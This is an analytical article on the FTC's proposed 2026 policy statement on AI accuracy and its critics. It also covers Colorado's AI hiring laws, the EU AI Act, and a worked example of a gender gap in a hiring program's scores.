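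According to PPC Land, the FTC doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Arnold & Porter warn that enforcement could extend beyond the big developers to companies that adapt somebody else's model or use it in their own products, which would include firms that sell hiring software.

### Is there an unaltered answer to suppress?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that the FTC has misunderstood how models work. They point out that a model isn't much use before post-training, which always involves human preferences, so developers have no "unaltered" model to go back to. In their view, accuracy is easy to define for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, less clear for one that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for the behaviour of a language model as a whole. Twenty-one attorneys general, including that of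 Massachusetts, also reject the premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable (State Attorneys General, 2026).

ZwillGen tested whether a "best" answer exists by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. No answer was wrong, because the question didn't define "influential", just as "Who is the best engineer?" doesn't define "best".

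These critics are right about models as a whole, but that doesn't refute the FTC's argument. The campaign groups themselves say that individual facts in an output can be accurate or inaccurate. To show that a developer made a factual answer less accurate, the FTC would need only the correct figure and evidence of what the developer did, not an unaltered model.

ZwillGen also disputes that reducing bias makes systems less accurate. Developers trained early face recognition systems mainly on white men's faces, and the systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Better training data reduced those errors, so the fairer systems were also more accurate. ZwillGen thinks the gap has now closed, while the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites a 2024 report as evidence that some systems still do worse with women and with Black and Asian people. Either way,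 face recognition shows that the two aims don't always conflict. The example works because everybody agrees on what a correct match is, but there is no comparable agreement about who would make the best engineer.

### What consumers expect

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, writing with eight other organisations, objects that the FTC hasn't identified any consumer whom a company deceived by complying with a state AI law or a civil rights law. To counter step 3, the Committee also cites surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI. The surveys don't quite refute the FTC, because people can distrust chatbots in general and still not check a particular answer.

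The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) looked at what companies promise. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and several other companies warn of mistakes in their terms. The FTC could reply that a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose a deliberate policy, since a customer who knows that a chatbot sometimes gets figures wrong still doesn't expect its developer to have chosen the wrong figure. But the warnings do make it harder to show that companies promised accuracy.

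The ACLU's objection concerns hiring, lending and housing. The ACLU argues that reasonable consumers expect AI tools to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so they aren't surprised when a company complies with those laws. This argument is persuasive where the law is clear and well known. It is less persuasive for a chatbot that gives false employment figures, because no discrimination law requires a chatbot to do that.

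### Speech and conduct

The ACLU distinguishes between what a chatbot says and how an employer uses a model, which the FTC's proposal treats together. It argues that developers are making editorial decisions like a newspaper's when they decide what a chatbot should say about a contested subject. The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can do about those decisions. Using a model to reject job applicants, however, is conduct, and governments have long regulated discriminatory conduct. By this reasoning, the FTC is wrong to propose policing the speech and obstructing state rules about the conduct.

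Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF ask what people would think if an agency told newspapers to stop letting ideology affect their reporting or else print a prominent disclaimer. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against what models say about climate science or vaccines. All three groups support FTC action against false advertising, which their argument would still allow.

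Some critics of the FTC's policy statement share the agency's dislike of state AI laws. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree that a patchwork of state rules would burden companies, and count more than 1,800 AI-related laws pending across the country. But they oppose "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and want Congress to set a national framework instead.

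Other support was also qualified. Sayyed (2026) thinks the FTC is right that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. The Cato Institute agrees that state laws raise free-speech problems but urges the FTC to use its own powers with restraint. ICLE also backs a national framework but says the proposal needs substantial revision because it gives companies little practical guidance.

The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on 31 July 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. A final version would explain to companies how the FTC intends to apply an existing law, but it would not create new legal duties by itself.

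### Colorado's two laws

The FTC singles out Colorado. The state's original law, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people, such as hiring. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies using these systems had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", adopt a risk management policy and assess a system's likely effects before using it. They also had to notify people before a decision and explain it afterwards.

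The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. A court suspended enforcement without ruling on that argument, because Colorado was about to replace the law.

The legislature passed the replacement in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk policies and impact assessments. It states that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions. An employer must tell applicants before using such a program. Applicants who receive an unfavorable decision can ask to see their data, correct mistakes and have a person review the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with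 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The FTC says the new version of Colorado's AI law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one, since the threat of liability could still push developers to alter a model's outputs. That seems unlikely for most of the remaining provisions. Telling applicants about a program doesn't make its scores less accurate, and letting them correct errors in their data should make the scores more accurate. The concern is more plausible for the discrimination rules, but those applied to employers before Colorado had any AI law.

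The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is also doubtful. The most direct kind of conflict arises when it is impossible to obey both laws, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that conflicts with the FTC Act in this way. The FTC's proposal suggests that a company could obey both by adjusting its model to comply with state law and disclosing the adjustment. No court has yet ruled on the question.

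### The European approach

The European Union, by contrast, requires developers of some systems to look for bias. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies programs for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Their developers must check the training data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative for the program's purpose, and as free of errors as possible.

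The Act requires developers to state in the instructions how accurate a high-risk program is and which measure of accuracy they used. It doesn't require equal scores for men and women. Under strict conditions, developers may also use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Hiding the group from a program can prevent it from correcting an error, as the unfair entrance test showed.

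These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring programs would start no later than December 2027.

Accuracy isn't always a defence under older EU law either. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. Better data wouldn't have changed the result, because the court applied a standard of equal treatment.

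### A hiring program whose scores differ by gender

Suppose a company scores applicants for engineering jobs with a program that gives men, on average, four more points than women. Someone who follows the FTC's reasoning will worry that a developer who closes the gap is suppressing an accurate result. The civil rights groups will suspect that the gap is discrimination. Neither side can show it is right without knowing what the score is supposed to predict.

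Here are invented averages for men and women the company has already hired:

| What the program could predict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from their manager, out of 100 | 74 | 70 |
| Designs that pass an independent check, out of 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Engineers still at the company after three years, out of 100 | 61 | 66 |

If applicants resemble these employees, a program that accurately predicts managers' ratings will score men four points higher on average. One that predicts design quality will show no gap, and one that predicts who stays will score women five points higher. A developer who switches from predicting ratings to predicting design quality will remove the four-point gap. The new program will predict ratings less accurately but design quality more accurately, since the old gap was an error in predicting design quality.

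So the score can't be called accurate or inaccurate until the company chooses a target for it. After that, tests can settle whether it is accurate. Simpler parts of the task, such as reading an applicant's degree correctly, can be checked without that choice.

The ACLU cites an algorithm at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU presents this as a flawed output, but the recommendations could have been accurate if LinkedIn had wanted to predict who would apply. For anyone who cares about qualifications, the mistake would be choosing to predict who would apply rather than who was qualified.

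The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law goes further and doubts that such programs can reliably predict human behaviour at all. That is too sweeping, since a weak prediction can still be better than a guess. But it is a good reason not to assume, as the FTC tends to in its argument, that a program's scores were accurate before anybody adjusted them.

How a developer closes the gap also matters. Adding four points to every woman's score while still advertising the program as a prediction of managers' ratings would be the kind of hidden change the FTC has in mind. It would probably also be illegal because Congress banned employers in 1991 from adjusting the results of employment tests by sex. Having the program predict something closer to the work itself doesn't require a different rule for women.

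American law already allows challenges to what a hiring program is trained to predict. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages one group can be illegal even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. An employer whose program favours men would have to show that the managers' ratings measure good engineering, not just that the program predicts them well. In a case that the ACLU cites, a court let a man pursue such a claim against the software company Workday after he applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs that used its screening tools.

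The FTC rejects this doctrine and announced in August 2026, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. It argues that unequal results can have innocent causes, and that companies can reliably protect themselves only by balancing their results by group, which means treating individuals according to their race or sex. That danger is real, because a nervous employer may find it simpler to hire equal numbers than to prove that its test is a good one. But the doctrine remains part of the Civil Rights Act, as American Banker points out, and no agency can repeal it.

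The FTC's deception rule would do little for the woman who lost four points, because it protects consumers from false claims about a product, and the customer here is the employer. If the seller truthfully says that the program predicts managers' ratings, it deceives nobody, even if the managers are biased. Colorado's new law gives her a notice and a human review, though the reviewer may trust the same ratings. Even with a perfectly fair target, the employer would still have to decide where to set the cut-off, based on which hiring mistake it considers worse.

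ZwillGen suggests that the FTC should simply ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence. For this program, the seller would have to say what the scores are meant to predict, report how well they predict it for men and for women, and show that it had checked for biased results.
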